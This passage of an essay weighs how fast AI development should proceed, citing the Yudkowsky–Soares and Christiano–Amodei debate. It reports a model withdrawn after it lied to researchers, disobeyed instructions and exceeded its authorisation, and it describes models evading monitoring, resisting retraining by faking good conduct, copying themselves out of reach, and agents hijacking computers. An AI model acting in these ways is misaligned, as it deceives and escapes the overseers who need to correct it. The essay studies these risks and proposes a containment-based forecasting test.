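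OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled the release in late September. The model was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding tasks less often, but had fallen short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what it had done.

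The cancellation is evidence that a developer can find a serious fault and act on it before release, even at a commercial cost. It also shows that a small version change can make a model behave worse, since GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly deceived people more often than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could act because it detected the deception in testing. But GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some kinds of monitoring, and if that trend continues, a later model could have the same fault without anyone noticing in time.

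### How much models improve during a trial

A trial also takes time, during which developers train stronger models. Researchers often measure progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete at a given success rate. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated that this length doubles about every four months, which means it grows about eightfold during a one-year trial. If the model on trial can complete tasks that take a person one working day, the newest models at the end of the year will complete tasks that take about eight working days.

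The trial's results still apply to the tested model, so a hospital that spent a year on the trial could keep using that model if its developer kept it available and unchanged. But customers and competitors will probably want the newer model, and a year of experience with the old one may be little help in predicting how the new one behaves on tasks eight times as long. If each step in a child machine's education takes a year to check, its education will fall far behind the technology.

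Task length does not measure danger, and the trend could slow, or speed up as AI does more of the work of improving AI. If task length doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year. The doubling time would have to rise to 12 months for models to become only twice as strong by this measure during a one-year trial. Developers who want to learn from each step before taking the next must therefore shorten their trials or slow down.

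### The argument that there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no pace of this kind would be safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that trial and error cannot solve the problem of controlling an AI far more intelligent than people. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. While an AI is weak, people can retrain it or switch it off, and they survive its mistakes.
2. At some level of ability, an AI could prevent people from correcting it, for example by copying itself to computers they do not control.
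3. Every safety method that people use on the first such AI will come from work on weaker ones.
4. If the method fails on that AI, nobody will be able to try again.

Ordinary engineering benefits greatly from repeated attempts. If each new design has a 50 per cent chance of working, and engineers survive their failures, they have a 97 per cent chance of success within five attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair. Parnas made a similar objection to missile defence, which also had to work the first time. Unlike a probe or a missile defence system, however, an AI system might resist being repaired.

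Under this argument, good conduct in a weak AI may also be poor evidence of how it will behave when it is stronger. An AI that wants to avoid retraining has a reason to behave well until it can prevent retraining. Even an AI that isn't pretending may behave differently when it has new options. Similarly, nobody can be sure how honest a cashier is if the till has always been locked. In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which they argue failed because many parts of human nature reassert themselves despite great efforts to suppress them.

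The Soviet comparison suggests but does not prove what training does to a network, because Soviet teachers worked on brains that evolution had already shaped, while training sets all of a network's weights. The stronger part of the argument is that the first AI able to escape correction will, by definition, be in a situation that no earlier AI has really been in, however slowly developers reach that point.

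Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone should stop developing more powerful AI. They propose an international treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. States would enforce the treaty, using force if necessary. They don't see gradual teaching as an alternative, because they think a teacher cannot correct the mistake that matters most.

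### Learning from intermediate systems

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that people must get safety right on the first AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but he thought they could learn something from earlier failures. Weaker systems can already deceive their users or cheat in training, and researchers can study these faults and try remedies. The first critical attempt might then resemble the first flight of a new airliner, which follows thousands of tests of its parts and many flights of similar aircraft.

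In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a related case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how training goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

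The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides. People stopped the agents, investigated and changed their methods, so they survived a bad intermediate system and learned from it. But Amodei also sees little room for error, and worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater ability could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

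Christiano's reply is most convincing if dangerous faults usually show up this early. It doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until the system can escape correction, the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Choosing the pace

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to independent evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei wants enough time to make each generation safe, and outsiders to confirm that companies have done so, but he does not want to halt training.

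He went further on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security has not improved enough by then. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work. Smaller research projects will continue and make up for some of the delay. At the current rate of doubling, task length grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks, which is a rough guide to how much progress the delay could postpone.

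Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and this period could grow. If each generation takes 60 days to build, the wait slows the cycle by about a fifth. If AI could build its successor in a day, the wait would stretch the cycle to 15 days. However capable the models became, the wait would limit them to about 26 generations a year. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most six generations a year at 60 days and four at 90.

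A company can set only its own pace. Amodei wants a law because he does not expect voluntary action to be enough. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September proposal, though Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would protect users, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build a stronger one.

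Governments have been less willing to slow down. The newsletter writer Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leadership called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they are still far from agreeing on a limit to the pace of development.

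Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further than a slowdown and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes people can build AI safely or how he would find out that he was wrong.

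### An observation that could separate the two sides

Both sides can accept that models have behaved badly in tests and that developers have corrected some of the faults. They disagree about what happens as models become more able to escape correction. If Christiano and Amodei are right, developers should be able to predict a somewhat stronger model's behavior by studying a weaker one, and dangerous faults should appear in mild forms first. Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that these predictions may hold for a long time and then fail badly once a model can get away with misbehaving.

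Developers could test this with a series of increasingly capable models. Before training each one, they would publish a forecast of how often it will try to escape or mislead its overseers when it seems to have a real chance of success. They would then give it such a chance inside a second layer of containment that it does not know about. Suppose the rates in four successive models are 8, 4, 2 and 1 per cent, and the developers forecast 0.5 per cent for the fifth. A result near 0.5 per cent would support the view that lessons carry over, while 30 per cent would suggest that the earlier models had behaved well because they were less capable.

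Evaluation awareness could spoil this test, since a low result might only mean that the model detected the test. Researchers would have to compare the result with the model's internal workings and its behavior in ordinary use. The test is also safe only if the containment holds, so researchers cannot safely run it on the system that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most, one that could defeat any containment.

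Successful forecasts could therefore make it more reasonable to take the next step, but they wouldn't prove that the final step will be safe. A badly failed forecast would be a stronger reason to stop, as long as it came while people still could. Amodei could answer Zvi's objection by stating in advance how large a forecasting error would make Anthropic stop.
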